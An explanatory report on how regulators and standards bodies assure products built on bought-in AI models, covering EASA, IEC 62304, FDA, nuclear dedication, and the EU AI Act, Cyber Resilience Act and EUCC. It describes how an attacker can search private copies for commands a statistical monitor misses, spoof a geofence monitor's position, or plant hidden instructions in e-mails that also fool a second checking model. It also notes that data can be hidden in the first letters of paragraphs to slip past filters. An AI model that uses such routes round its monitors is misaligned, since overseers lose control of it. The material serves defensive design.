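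EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. They can then monitor the model's output and switch to a traditional backup. This can make up for gaps in explainability and in the evidence about training, but not for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics assessment. The safety assessment must also cover the monitor, and may require it to be independent of the model. EASA expects such protection to be needed more when the AI has more authority or a more critical job.

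For a model bought off the shelf, the developer must take account of the operating conditions in the supplier's documentation, prepare its own test data and keep track of versions. If it uses only some of the model's functions, it should deactivate the rest. This is difficult with a language model, because abilities such as writing computer code are not in separate modules that can be switched off. The developer can rely on the supplier's documentation to meet several objectives on training. If the documentation is inadequate, the developer becomes responsible for those objectives, but it may have no access to the training process and so no way to meet them.

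If a developer trains a bought model further, the work increases because EASA then applies nearly all its objectives for data, learning and implementation, much as if the developer had trained the model from scratch. Reusing an approved model can require much less work. Most of the evidence about data and training remains valid if the developer only moves the model to a new computer, but almost every objective applies again if a model approved for detecting aircraft is to detect drones instead.

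EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the public had three months to comment. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow safety-related systems to learn during operation. Developers could retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position in the same article. It considers black-box systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses and wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system.

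The proposal is a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect it to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. The consultation closed on 12 August.

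In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) explained that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. This applies to tools that approved organisations use, not to systems on board aircraft. But the reasoning is the same as for a monitor, because thoroughly checking the output reduces the need for evidence about the tool.

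### Why attackers are harder to contain than faults

The hazard calculation treats misbehaviour and missed detections as matters of chance. An attacker can choose inputs for which both happen together.

Suppose the monitor is a statistical detector that recognises 9,999 out of 10,000 dangerous commands. An attacker with private copies of the model and the monitor can search for a dangerous command that the monitor misses, which would take about 10,000 tries on average, and then use only that command. If the real system responds as the copies did, the hazard rate depends only on how often the attacker sends it.

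A monitor that checks every possible case against a definite rule is much harder to defeat. The geofence monitor compares the drone's position with a boundary, and the autopilot cannot interfere with that comparison. An attacker would have to falsify the monitor's own sensor readings, perhaps by transmitting false satellite-navigation signals, which could give the autopilot a false position too. The input manager may detect that the reported position disagrees with the drone's motion sensors, but a check designed to catch a broken sensor might miss a false position that drifts slowly and plausibly.

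An attacker might also trigger the backup. Someone who can make a drone falsely detect that it has crossed its fence can end the flight without defeating the monitor.

Engineers can often use service records to estimate how frequently an altimeter breaks, but past attacks are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen next year. EASA is therefore right not to let a monitor compensate for gaps in information security. According to the British Standards Institution, the planned TS 22440 series will include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. These will not give certifiers a miss probability for the monitor that remains valid under attack.

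### A monitor for the e-mail assistant

The assistant's language model would be the complex function. The access-control module could be both monitor and switch, checking each action the model requests and blocking those outside the limits. The recovery function could put the message in an official's inbox and take no further action. In this respect the assistant is easier to protect than an aircraft, which cannot stop in flight to wait for a decision. An urgent message might wait too long, but the office could set a deadline for officials to handle blocked messages.

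Instead of requiring an official to approve every outgoing message, the monitor could allow some replies under narrower rules:

- The assistant may reply only to the address that the office has on record for the sender.
- While handling a message, it may read only that message and the sender's own case file.
- It may send no more than one reply per message without approval.

Evaluators could test these rules and read the code that enforces them. They should assume that every incoming message takes complete control of the model, and then work out what the rules still permit. A hidden instruction could not make the assistant send the day's correspondence to a stranger, but it could make the assistant send a sender's own file back to that sender, or write a rude or false reply. If the office could not accept these outcomes, the developer would need tighter rules.

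The rules also depend on knowing who sent the message. An attacker might forge a citizen's address to make the assistant open that citizen's file. The reply would still go to the address on record, but its contents might be false. The assistant therefore needs an assured check of the sender's identity, which would serve the same purpose as an aircraft's input manager.

Limiting what the model can read protects confidential information better than searching its replies for it. A search might find a case number but miss the same number spelled out in words or hidden in the first letters of a paragraph. A model that has never received another citizen's file cannot disclose it in any form, as long as the model keeps no memory of earlier messages and the developer did not train it on the office's files.

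The approach fails for summaries. A program can check whether an address is on a list, but no simple rule determines whether a summary of a long complaint is accurate and includes the important points. The developer could have a second language model compare the summary with the original, which would probably catch some accidental mistakes. But that model would have to read the same message, so an attacker could include instructions for both models. The second model would also be unassured, so it could not serve as the safety monitor under ASTM's standard.

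The developer could make part of the task checkable by having the assistant quote the original message. Ordinary software can check that each quoted sentence appears in the message, but not whether the model left out a sentence that would have changed the official's decision.

An official could act as the backup, since ASTM allows a person to perform the recovery function. But the official would have to read the original message to notice a false summary, which would remove most of the summary's benefit. ASTM forbids operation in conditions without a monitor. The office could apply this rule by using summaries to sort the mail but requiring officials to read the original before they decide a case. The certificate could then cover the limits on reading and sending at EAL4, and the security target should state that it makes no claim about the accuracy of summaries.

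## Medical devices: accepting software with no development record

A monitor can limit what a complex part does, but the product's maker still has to decide whether the part is fit to buy. Medical device makers face this decision all the time. Chen (2026) lists operating systems, hardware drivers, encryption modules and database engines among the bought-in software in modern devices, and concludes that nobody can build a modern device without such parts.

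IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, has a category called software of unknown provenance, or SOUP. According to the definition quoted in Innolitics' *Off-the-Shelf Software*, it covers generally available software that was not developed for use in the device, and older software without adequate development records. SOUP can therefore include a device maker's own old code if its records are inadequate, as well as a language model bought from a supplier. *Extending SOUP to ML Models When Designing Certified Medical Systems* (Stirbu, Granlund and colleagues, 2021) discusses how the idea might apply to trained models.

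Suppose a company makes a triage tool for hospitals. Patients describe their symptoms in an app, and a third-party language model sorts the patients into emergency, same-day and routine cases.

### What the maker must do under IEC 62304

The maker first assigns the software a safety class. MathWorks' *IEC 62304* explains that software is class A if it cannot cause injury, class B if it could cause non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. Under the standard, the maker must assume that the software will fail and consider the worst case, after allowing for protections outside the software. A cautious aircraft certifier similarly assumes that an unexamined function will misbehave on every flight. The triage tool could tell a patient with a heart attack to wait a week, so it belongs in class C unless something outside the software, such as a nurse who speaks to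 every patient, makes serious harm unlikely.

| Duty for each SOUP part | Classes |
|---|---|
| Record its name, manufacturer and exact version | A, B, C |
| Plan how to handle updates, fixes and the end of support | A, B, C |
| State what it must do and how well | B, C |
| List the hardware and software it needs | B, C |
| Review the supplier's published faults | B, C |
| Analyse how its failures could cause harm | B, C |
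| Identify any separation from other software needed to control risk | C |

None of these duties requires the part's source code or design documents, even in class C. Under IEC 62304, a higher class mainly requires the maker to know more about what it needs from the part and what happens when the part fails. A higher Common Criteria level, by contrast, requires more evidence about every part that a claim depends on.

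The maker can take most of a database's required functions from its manual, but a language model's supplier promises nothing about triage, so the maker has to write those requirements. The maker might require the model to recognise at least 99.9% of emergencies, answer within ten seconds and return one of three permitted labels. The requirements should also limit false alarms, since a model that sent everyone to the emergency department would recognise every emergency. The maker would need about 3,000 test emergencies without a miss to support the 99.9% figure, by the rule of 3.

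The list of conditions is longer than for ordinary software. If the maker runs the model on its own computers, it can record the processor, the program that runs the weights, the standing instructions and the settings that control how much the answers vary. If it rents the model, the supplier owns most of the hardware and software and may change them without notice.

Reviewing published faults is the hardest duty. An operating system's supplier typically publishes numbered faults, with the affected versions and the conditions that trigger each one. Model suppliers publish general warnings, such as that a model may invent facts or perform worse in some languages. A triage maker cannot tell from such a warning whether the model overlooks chest pain when a patient mentions it last. A later version may not fix a known fault, because retraining can remove one mistake and introduce others. The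 maker can search research papers and other users' reports, but in practice it has to compile its own fault list by testing.

When analysing failures, the maker would consider a missed emergency, an invented symptom, a late answer, an answer outside the three labels, and different answers to the same message. The maker needs a way to prevent harm from each. Ordinary software can reject an invalid label and send the patient to a nurse, but it can't detect a valid label that is wrong for the patient.

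Separation helps here because the maker could restrict the model to turning the patient's description into a list of symptoms, and have ordinary software assign the urgency from the hospital's written rules. The model would have no access to those rules or to the patient's record. If the model left chest pain off the list, however, the rules would still give the wrong result, so the app should show patients the list and ask them to correct it.

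### How FDA documentation rises with risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices before sale. Its nonbinding guidance, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), recommends what makers should submit about generally available software whose life cycle they do not control. The guidance has two levels of documentation.

At the Basic level, the maker describes the software and its exact version, explains why it suits the device, assesses its risks, and supplies test plans, test results and a current list of defects. The Enhanced level applies if a failure could probably cause death or serious injury. The maker must then also give assurance that the supplier's development methods were adequate for this use, and show how it would keep the software working if the supplier changed or abandoned it.

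FDA lists an app that helps assess mild concussion as an example of the Basic level, and software that screens images for eye disease as an example of the Enhanced level. In both examples, the off-the-shelf parts are operating systems or cloud platforms, not the model that does the medical work.

The triage tool would need Enhanced documentation, the higher of FDA's two levels. A nurse's check would not change that, because FDA judges the risk before any protective measures. Under the international standard, IEC 62304, protections outside the software can lower the class, so the same tool could be in class B.

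The extra evidence at the Enhanced level resembles the evidence that the e-mail assistant lacked at EAL3, since only the supplier can describe how it trained the model. FDA lets the supplier send confidential details straight to the agency in a master file, which the device maker never sees, much as a chip's evaluation report bypasses the card developer. Without such assurance, the maker can still argue that its protective measures reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. FDA says that the software may be unsuitable only if that argument also fails. A maker with a secretive supplier therefore has a strong reason to limit what the model can do.

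### Freezing the version

Almost all of this evidence concerns one version of the software. FDA says a device should ideally check the title, version and configuration of all its software at start-up, and shut down safely if anything is wrong. If a maker allows several versions of a component, it should validate the device with each.

A maker that downloads an open-weight model can meet this recommendation easily. It stores the weights, computes a checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), and has the device check the weights against it before use. The model then stays the same for as long as the maker has hardware to run it.

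Renting a model gives the maker less control. Suppliers often offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but they decide when to retire them. The triage tool can read the version name that the supplier's server reports, but cannot inspect the model's weights. FDA warns that an off-the-shelf component available today may not exist in two years. A rented model may be withdrawn sooner. A maker should at least obtain a written commitment to a fixed version, a minimum period of support, and enough notice to test a replacement.

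Freezing a model also has drawbacks, because its known faults remain and its medical knowledge goes out of date. Another reason to keep the hospital's rules in ordinary software instead of the model is that they can then be changed without retraining.

After an unannounced update, the device runs a different model from the one tested on the 3,000 emergencies. The new model may be better on average but worse at recognising strokes. FDA recommends that after a component changes, the maker repeat its tests on the whole system (a full regression test), but a maker that does not know about the change has no reason to do so.

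*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a nightly test for catching such changes that the firm proposed to FDA in 2024. A larger test detects a change more reliably. Suppose the model misses 1% of emergencies and an update raises this to 3%. If the maker runs 100 fresh emergency cases each night and sounds an alarm at four or more misses, it has only a 35% chance of detecting the change on the first night, and it would get a false alarm about once every 54 nights if the model hadn't changed. With 1,000 cases, it would expect 10 misses before the update and 30 after, which are much easier to tell apart. Even then, a whole day's patients may use the changed model before the next test.

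### Language models as off-the-shelf parts

Regulators have begun to apply these ideas directly to language models. In April 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published a draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management*, which tells makers to follow good SOUP practice when they use third-party language models. They should examine the supplier's credibility and the model's origin, version history, update frequency and promised support. The draft also lists changes in a third-party model as a cause of declining performance. It is not a regulation, and it does not explain what a maker should do if the supplier won't answer its questions.

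St John Lynch, McHugh and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Pre-trained 3rd Party AI Models in Medical Device Software Development* that pre-trained models are software of unknown provenance (SOUP), but that the usual SOUP requirements miss many of their risks, such as poisoned training data and bias learned before the device manufacturer obtained the model. They would require documents on a model's structure, origin and training, and worst-case testing if the supplier provides no such documents. China issued a standard for pre-trained models in medical devices in 2024, but they found no equivalent in Europe or the United States.

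They also asked 44 people at a medical device security conference in October 2025 how they would classify a pre-trained model. 34% chose SOUP and 43% chose "AI component". The sample was small, and someone who calls a model an AI component could also treat it as SOUP. But a company that fails to recognise a model as SOUP may never start the work the standard requires.

FDA has not yet settled its position. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no policy. According to Innolitics, testers under the paper's approach would assess the finished device as the maker intends to deploy it, not just the underlying model. They would test its medical knowledge and safety behaviour, including resistance to prompt injection, and then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. For triage, the paper counts sending too many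 patients to the emergency department as a harm, along with sending too few.

The paper also suggests a voluntary master file in which the supplier of a general-purpose model could tell FDA in confidence about the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known medical failures and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. Innolitics points out that the file would not authorise the model for any use, so each device maker would still have to prove its own product. FDA acknowledges that suppliers have little incentive to disclose this information. A supplier that earns a tiny share of its revenue from medical customers may well decline.

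Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is weighing how to handle changes made by a model's supplier, as distinct from the device maker's own updates. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that patients, clinicians and companies filed hundreds of comments. The director of FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

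### A cleared device with a language model

FDA has cleared at least one device of this kind. In June 2026, the American company UpDoc announced that it had received clearance on 23 December 2025 for what it calls the first medical software with patient-facing language models. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) describes the announcement.

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, including the glucose targets and the maximum dose. Patients report their glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text. The language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, as Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains. According to the company's summary, published with the clearance letter from FDA (2025), the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report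 a symptom that the plan does not cover. The summary also says that, by default, no single adjustment changes the dose by more than 20%.

The triage maker could use this same separation, and it has the same weak point there. If a patient says "one eighteen" and the model records 180, the algorithm will calculate correctly from the wrong number and may raise the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) likewise identifies the main risk as the model failing to extract and pass on the right facts.

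UpDoc did no clinical testing for the clearance. FDA accepted software, security and usability tests, along with a comparison to an older insulin calculator. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* does not mention a language model. News reports in 2024 said that UpDoc used GPT-4 and Google models, but Innolitics found no model or version named in the public record of the clearance. FDA's reviewers may have seen more than they published.

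The clearance also approved a plan for future changes, which lets UpDoc make certain updates without a new submission. These include new insulin products, languages and ways to enter data. Every update must leave the dose calculation deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. The published list of permitted updates has no category for replacing the language model, so UpDoc would presumably have to assess separately whether such a change needed a new clearance.

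Outsiders can easily miss devices like this one. In 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* reported that FDA did not appear to have authorised any device with generative AI. AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* reports that FDA plans to explore ways to tag devices that contain large general-purpose models. A tag with the model's name and version would also let hospitals find every affected device when someone discovers a fault, which was hard after ROCA.

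### How nuclear plants accept commercial parts

American nuclear plants buy some safety parts from suppliers that have no nuclear quality programme. Before a plant can use such a part, the plant or a specialist firm must complete a process called commercial-grade dedication. Engineers identify the part's critical characteristics, those it needs to perform its safety function, and verify them by one or more of four methods.

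| Method | For a relay | For a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Special tests and inspections | Measure how fast samples close | Test the chosen version on the product's own task |
| Survey of the supplier | Visit the factory and check its quality controls | Examine the supplier's control of data, training and releases |
| Inspection at source | Watch workers make and test this batch | Observe the training run |
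| Performance history | Review records from earlier use | Review failures in comparable products |

The buyer of a model could begin with special tests. Every copy of a weights file is identical, so these tests, unlike tests of relays, don't have to account for variation between batches. But they cannot rule out rare faults or planted triggers, as the backdoor experiments showed. Nuclear engineers found a similar limit when plants began to buy digital equipment. Guidance published in 1996 by the nuclear industry's research institute treats dependability as a separate characteristic that testing alone usually cannot verify, because it depends on how the supplier developed the product.

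That makes the supplier survey important, but a major AI laboratory is unlikely to let a small triage company inspect it. Nuclear operators share the results of supplier audits, and device makers could do the same. An AAL-2 audit would provide some of the evidence they need if it covered the right version and properties.

Inspection at source is mostly impractical because the supplier has usually finished training before the buyer chooses the model. If the buyer paid for extra training on medical data, it could inspect only that stage.

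The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricted the use of performance history in 1989. A plant may rely on it alone only if the record comes from across the industry and applies directly to the characteristics and use in question, and an audit has confirmed that the manufacturer controls changes to the product. A supplier that updates its model without notice would fail the audit condition.

### How much past use can prove

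Suppliers often cite how many people already use their models. The rule of 3 can turn this record of use into an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit depends on which uses are counted.

Suppose a supplier reports that its model handled 10 million conversations last year without a known case of harm. Taken at face value, this gives an upper limit of 3 in 10 million. But the triage maker wants to know how often the model misses an emergency. If 1% of the conversations were about symptoms and 2% of those were emergencies, only 2,000 are relevant, and the limit becomes

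3 / 2,000 = 0.15%

This still assumes that somebody would have reported every miss. A patient whom the model wrongly reassures may go to hospital the next day and never tell the supplier. If people report a fraction r of the failures, the record shows only failures that both happen and get reported, so the limit on the true rate is

p ≈ 3 / (r · n)

With r = 5% and n = 2,000, the upper limit on the share of emergencies the model misses is 3%. If the supplier also replaced the model every three months, the current version has handled at most about 500 of the 2,000 emergencies, and the limit rises to 12%, even though the full record covers 10 million conversations.

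A new version resets the count because training can change the answer to any input. The maker can recover some evidence by running the new version on recorded cases with known correct answers, but it is then relying on a test rather than on the history.

New users or conditions reset the count for a different reason. The limit applies to the mix of cases in the record, and a model that served mainly healthy adults may have seen very few children. Conventional software can fail in the same way. The Ariane 5 rocket reused, unchanged, a part of the guidance software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4, but the new rocket built up horizontal speed faster. On its first flight in 1996, one number grew too large for the space reserved for it, and the rocket was lost about 40 seconds after lift-off.

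Unreported failures can make a record look perfect. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults, but separate hardware locks kept it from harming anyone. The manufacturer removed those locks in the new machine and relied on the software, although the years of safe use were evidence only for the software and the locks together. The triage maker should be careful with a history from hospitals where nurses check every result, because the nurses may have caught the software's errors.

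Past use is better evidence for a component such as a mathematical library, if the version stays fixed, the calls are similar and the device logs each failure automatically. FDA recommends that device makers search for other users' experience with an off-the-shelf component as part of a wider safety analysis, not as a substitute for testing.

FDA is now considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers and has campaigned for this exchange, correctly argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the software on one group of patients. Planned monitoring can also solve the reporting problem, because independent clinicians would review a sample of real conversations instead of waiting for complaints. But a random sample would have to be large. To show that the tool misses fewer than 1% of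 emergencies, the clinicians would need to review about 300 emergencies without finding a miss, which means about 15,000 conversations if 2% are emergencies. They could work faster by starting from patients who later needed emergency treatment, but they would overlook those who went to another hospital or died at home.

Patients would also bear the risk while the evidence accumulated. A hospital could reduce this risk by first running the tool in the background, with nurses making every decision and clinicians comparing the tool's answers with theirs. Each month would add to a record for the relevant version and patients, but the maker would have to restart the record whenever the supplier changed the model.

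## European law: who answers for a bought-in model

An American device maker can ask a model's supplier for documents, but the supplier may refuse. European Union law entitles the maker to some of those documents. It also holds the maker responsible for how the whole product behaves, including parts the maker has never examined. The main rules for the e-mail assistant come from the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (which covers hardware and software products in general) and the EUCC, the EU's Common Criteria scheme.

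### Whether the assistant is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to providers of high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The assistant's developer is therefore its provider, even though another firm trained the model.

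The assistant as described so far would not be high-risk. The Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, law enforcement and migration, and answering general correspondence is not among them. The assistant would become high-risk if the office paid welfare benefits and the developer intended the assistant to help decide who is entitled to them, because Annex III includes AI that public authorities use for that purpose. A version that only summarised applications might still not be high-risk, since the Act exempts systems that do purely preparatory work. But the exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, for example by assessing their health or finances from their letters. A developer who relies on the exemption must document the reasons.

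The office itself could also make the assistant high-risk by buying the ordinary version and using it to assess benefit claims. The office would then become the provider. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original developer would have to give the office technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Many developers will probably do so, because it takes only one sentence in the terms of sale.

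### What applies in December 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but left model suppliers' duties in place. The AI Act dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), and the Cyber Resilience Act dates come from Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

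| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI Act: documentation from suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
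| Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act: all other duties, including checks on components | 11 December 2027 |
| EUCC: certificates available | February 2025 |
| EUCC: definitions of minor and major change | 29 December 2025 |

The developer can therefore already expect documentation from the model's supplier, unless the model was on the market before August 2025, in which case the supplier has until August 2027. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. If the developer sells a benefits version before December 2027, those duties will apply to it once its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change.

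### What the model's supplier must provide

Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to give documentation to any company that intends to build on one of these models, whether or not the resulting product is high-risk. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations. It must include at least the intended tasks, acceptable uses, architecture, number of weights, format and maximum size of inputs, technical means of integration, and type and origin of the training data.

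The list does not include the results of attack tests. Suppliers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must test them against attacks, but they document the tests for the Commission's AI Office, not for their customers. By comparison, the evaluators of a smart card receive a record of the attacks on its chip.

The benefits version would give its developer a stronger claim on the model's supplier. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any part in it to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added "AI model" to the parts the article names. Schnurr (2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*) argues that the supplier must at least hand over whatever the provider needs for compliance and cannot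 reasonably find out for itself. He considers a request legitimate if it relates to a specific duty, and says the provider can ask for more when the part has more influence on the system's risks. The assistant's developer could ask for a great deal, because most of the risk comes from the model.

Several gaps remain:

- The Act does not settle what happens when the developer rents the model through a cloud company and has no contract with the firm that trained it. Schnurr recommends passing the information along the existing contracts, but acknowledges that Article 25(4) is largely silent about agreements further up the chain.
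- Suppliers may try to exclude high-risk uses in their terms. Article 25(4) has no rule that allows this. Schnurr would accept a clear exclusion unless the supplier had marketed the model for such uses or knowingly accepted them.
- The clause in Article 25 that protects trade secrets refers to other paragraphs, not to the written agreement. For the agreement, the protection appears only in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not itself binding.

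### Open-weight models

Article 25(4) exempts parts that anyone can obtain under a free and open-source licence. Recital 89 explains that the developers of these parts should not have duties towards every company that uses their work, though it encourages them to publish documentation such as model cards. The exemption excludes general-purpose models, so the supplier of an open-weight language model has to make a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system that uses it.

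Article 53, by contrast, releases suppliers from the duty to document a model for customers if the licence is free and open-source, the weights and information about the architecture and use are public, and the model poses no systemic risk. The developer of a benefits assistant built on such a model would need an agreement with a supplier that owes it no standard documentation. The supplier may not know that the developer exists, because the developer only downloaded a file. Schnurr's proposal to limit Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract about the high-risk system would remove this difficulty, but it would also leave the developer with no claim.

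The developer could instead become the model's provider by modifying it enough. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, the Commission sets the threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 100 million words of office correspondence takes roughly 10^20 operations, whereas a third of a large model's original training might be 3 × 10^24. The supplier therefore keeps its duties for the original model, and the developer answers for the assistant.

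### The cybersecurity requirement

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in an e-mail is such an attempt. The Act does not set a maximum success rate for attacks or a minimum attack potential, and requires only that the protection suit the circumstances and the risks.

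The requirement applies to the whole AI system. The Common Criteria let a developer draw a boundary that leaves out the model, but EU law does not, because without the model there would be no AI system. However, the provider of a benefits assistant would normally carry out the conformity assessment itself, so EU law makes the developer answer for the model without requiring anyone independent to examine it.

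Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to the requirement. The guide covers supply-chain attacks, such as malicious software libraries or tampered hardware, and calls for rigorous verification of every element in the chain. For a bought-in model, the developer would have to rely on tests, supplier records and limits on what the model can do.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

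Makers usually show that they meet an EU requirement by following a harmonised standard, one the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the product complies. The relevant draft for Article 15 is prEN 18282, from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. The modular protection profile proposed in Rome takes its list of assets from this draft.

The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *oSIST prEN 18282:2026* (2026), covers five kinds of threat: data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs that mislead the model, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. It defines indirect prompt injection and has a separate clause on generative models. The testing chapter covers tests for resistance to poisoning, attacks by red teams (testers acting as adversaries), assumptions about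 what the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. Conventional cybersecurity is outside the draft's scope, so it would not replace an evaluation of the assistant's access-control module.

The draft lets a provider that cannot reasonably apply a technique use other measures, if it justifies them in the technical documentation. This could help the assistant's developer, who cannot keep poisoned documents out of training data that another firm collected years earlier. The developer might instead restrict the assistant to one citizen's file at a time and explain why that limits the damage from a backdoor. But this could also let a developer avoid a difficult test by calling it impractical, and under self-assessment nobody would routinely challenge that claim before the product went on sale.

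The standard is not yet in force. CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives 7 May 2026 as the start of the enquiry, when national bodies comment, and forecasts publication on 12 January 2027. In Germany, the public could comment until 15 July, according to DIN (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported in December that EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to appear in the Official Journal. It was cited there about a year after its enquiry. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in mid-2027, around six months before the first high-risk duties apply.

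To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final vote if the enquiry was positive. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, developers may have to work with a first edition that still has known faults.

### What an EUCC certificate would prove

Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities also presume that a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme meets the requirements of Article 15, provided that the Official Journal has cited the scheme. This presumption applies only to the requirements that the certificate covers, so an EAL4 certificate that left out the model would give no presumption about hidden instructions.

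The EUCC has two assurance levels, which ENISA maps to AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria's requirements for vulnerability analysis. AVA_VAN has five levels of its own:

| EUCC level | Vulnerability analysis | EALs that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| High | AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 | EAL4 to EAL7 |

Laboratories need accreditation for the lower level. For "high", the national authority must also authorise them, after they show that they can test resistance to state-of-the-art attacks by skilled and well-resourced actors.

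Under this mapping, the assistant would reach EAL1 or EAL2 with the model inside the boundary and receive a "substantial" certificate, a word that may suggest more than a shallow examination. Awkwardly, the same product could receive a "high" certificate with the model outside. However, the EU level depends on the vulnerability analysis, not the design documents, so an EAL2 evaluation with the vulnerability analysis of EAL4 would count as "high" if a certification body accepted it. That would be a better use of the label than an EAL4 certificate that excludes the model.

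Buyers at least get more information than before. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), which amended the EUCC, requires ENISA to publish every security target. The certification report must list the evaluated components with their versions, state the assumptions about the environment in understandable terms, and describe relevant threats that the product does not counter. An office that reads the report on the "high" assistant should be able to learn that nobody evaluated the model.

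### How a model update would be classed

The same amendment defines a change as major if it may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate, and as minor if it does not. The product's certification body decides whether a change is major or minor. After a minor change, the body writes a maintenance report and the certificate stands, whereas a major change should lead to re-evaluation. Several minor changes can together amount to a major one, and the amendment states that even a bug fix may be major because its effects are unpredictable.

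If the model is inside the boundary, new weights should count as a major change. Most of the evaluators' evidence comes from tests on the old weights, and comparing the two files can't show that the new model resists the same attacks. The classification is clearest when the supplier retrained the model to stop it following a hidden instruction that had worked, because the amendment lists repairing an exploitable vulnerability as an example of a major change. A developer who wants to fix the assistant quickly therefore faces a new evaluation each time.

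When the model is outside the boundary, replacing it looks like a minor change, because the amendment's examples of minor changes include changes to the environment that leave the certified target untouched. A certification body could still call the replacement major, since the definition of a major change also covers changes in the environment that may reduce assurance, but the security target already assumes that the model works as intended. The rules thus make it easier to keep a certificate for an assistant whose model nobody evaluated. A certification body could reduce this advantage by naming the model's version in the assumptions and treating any other version as outside the certificate.

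An unchanged model can lose its certificate too. If a new kind of attack appears, the certification body may reassess the product and then confirm, replace or withdraw the certificate.

Under the AI Act, by contrast, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A developer could plan for new versions of the model and set in advance the tests each must pass, much as UpDoc's clearance allows certain updates to its insulin software. The same update might then be major under the EUCC but not substantial under the AI Act. But a plan works only if the supplier announces its updates. If the supplier replaces the model without saying so, the change escapes both sets of rules until somebody notices it.

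### Due diligence under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act would apply to both versions of the assistant if the developer sells it as software for the office to install. Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party parts, including free and open-source software, so that those parts do not compromise the product's security. The Act's recitals suggest checking for a CE mark, regular security updates, and vulnerabilities listed in public databases, or carrying out further security tests. Manufacturers should do more for riskier parts.

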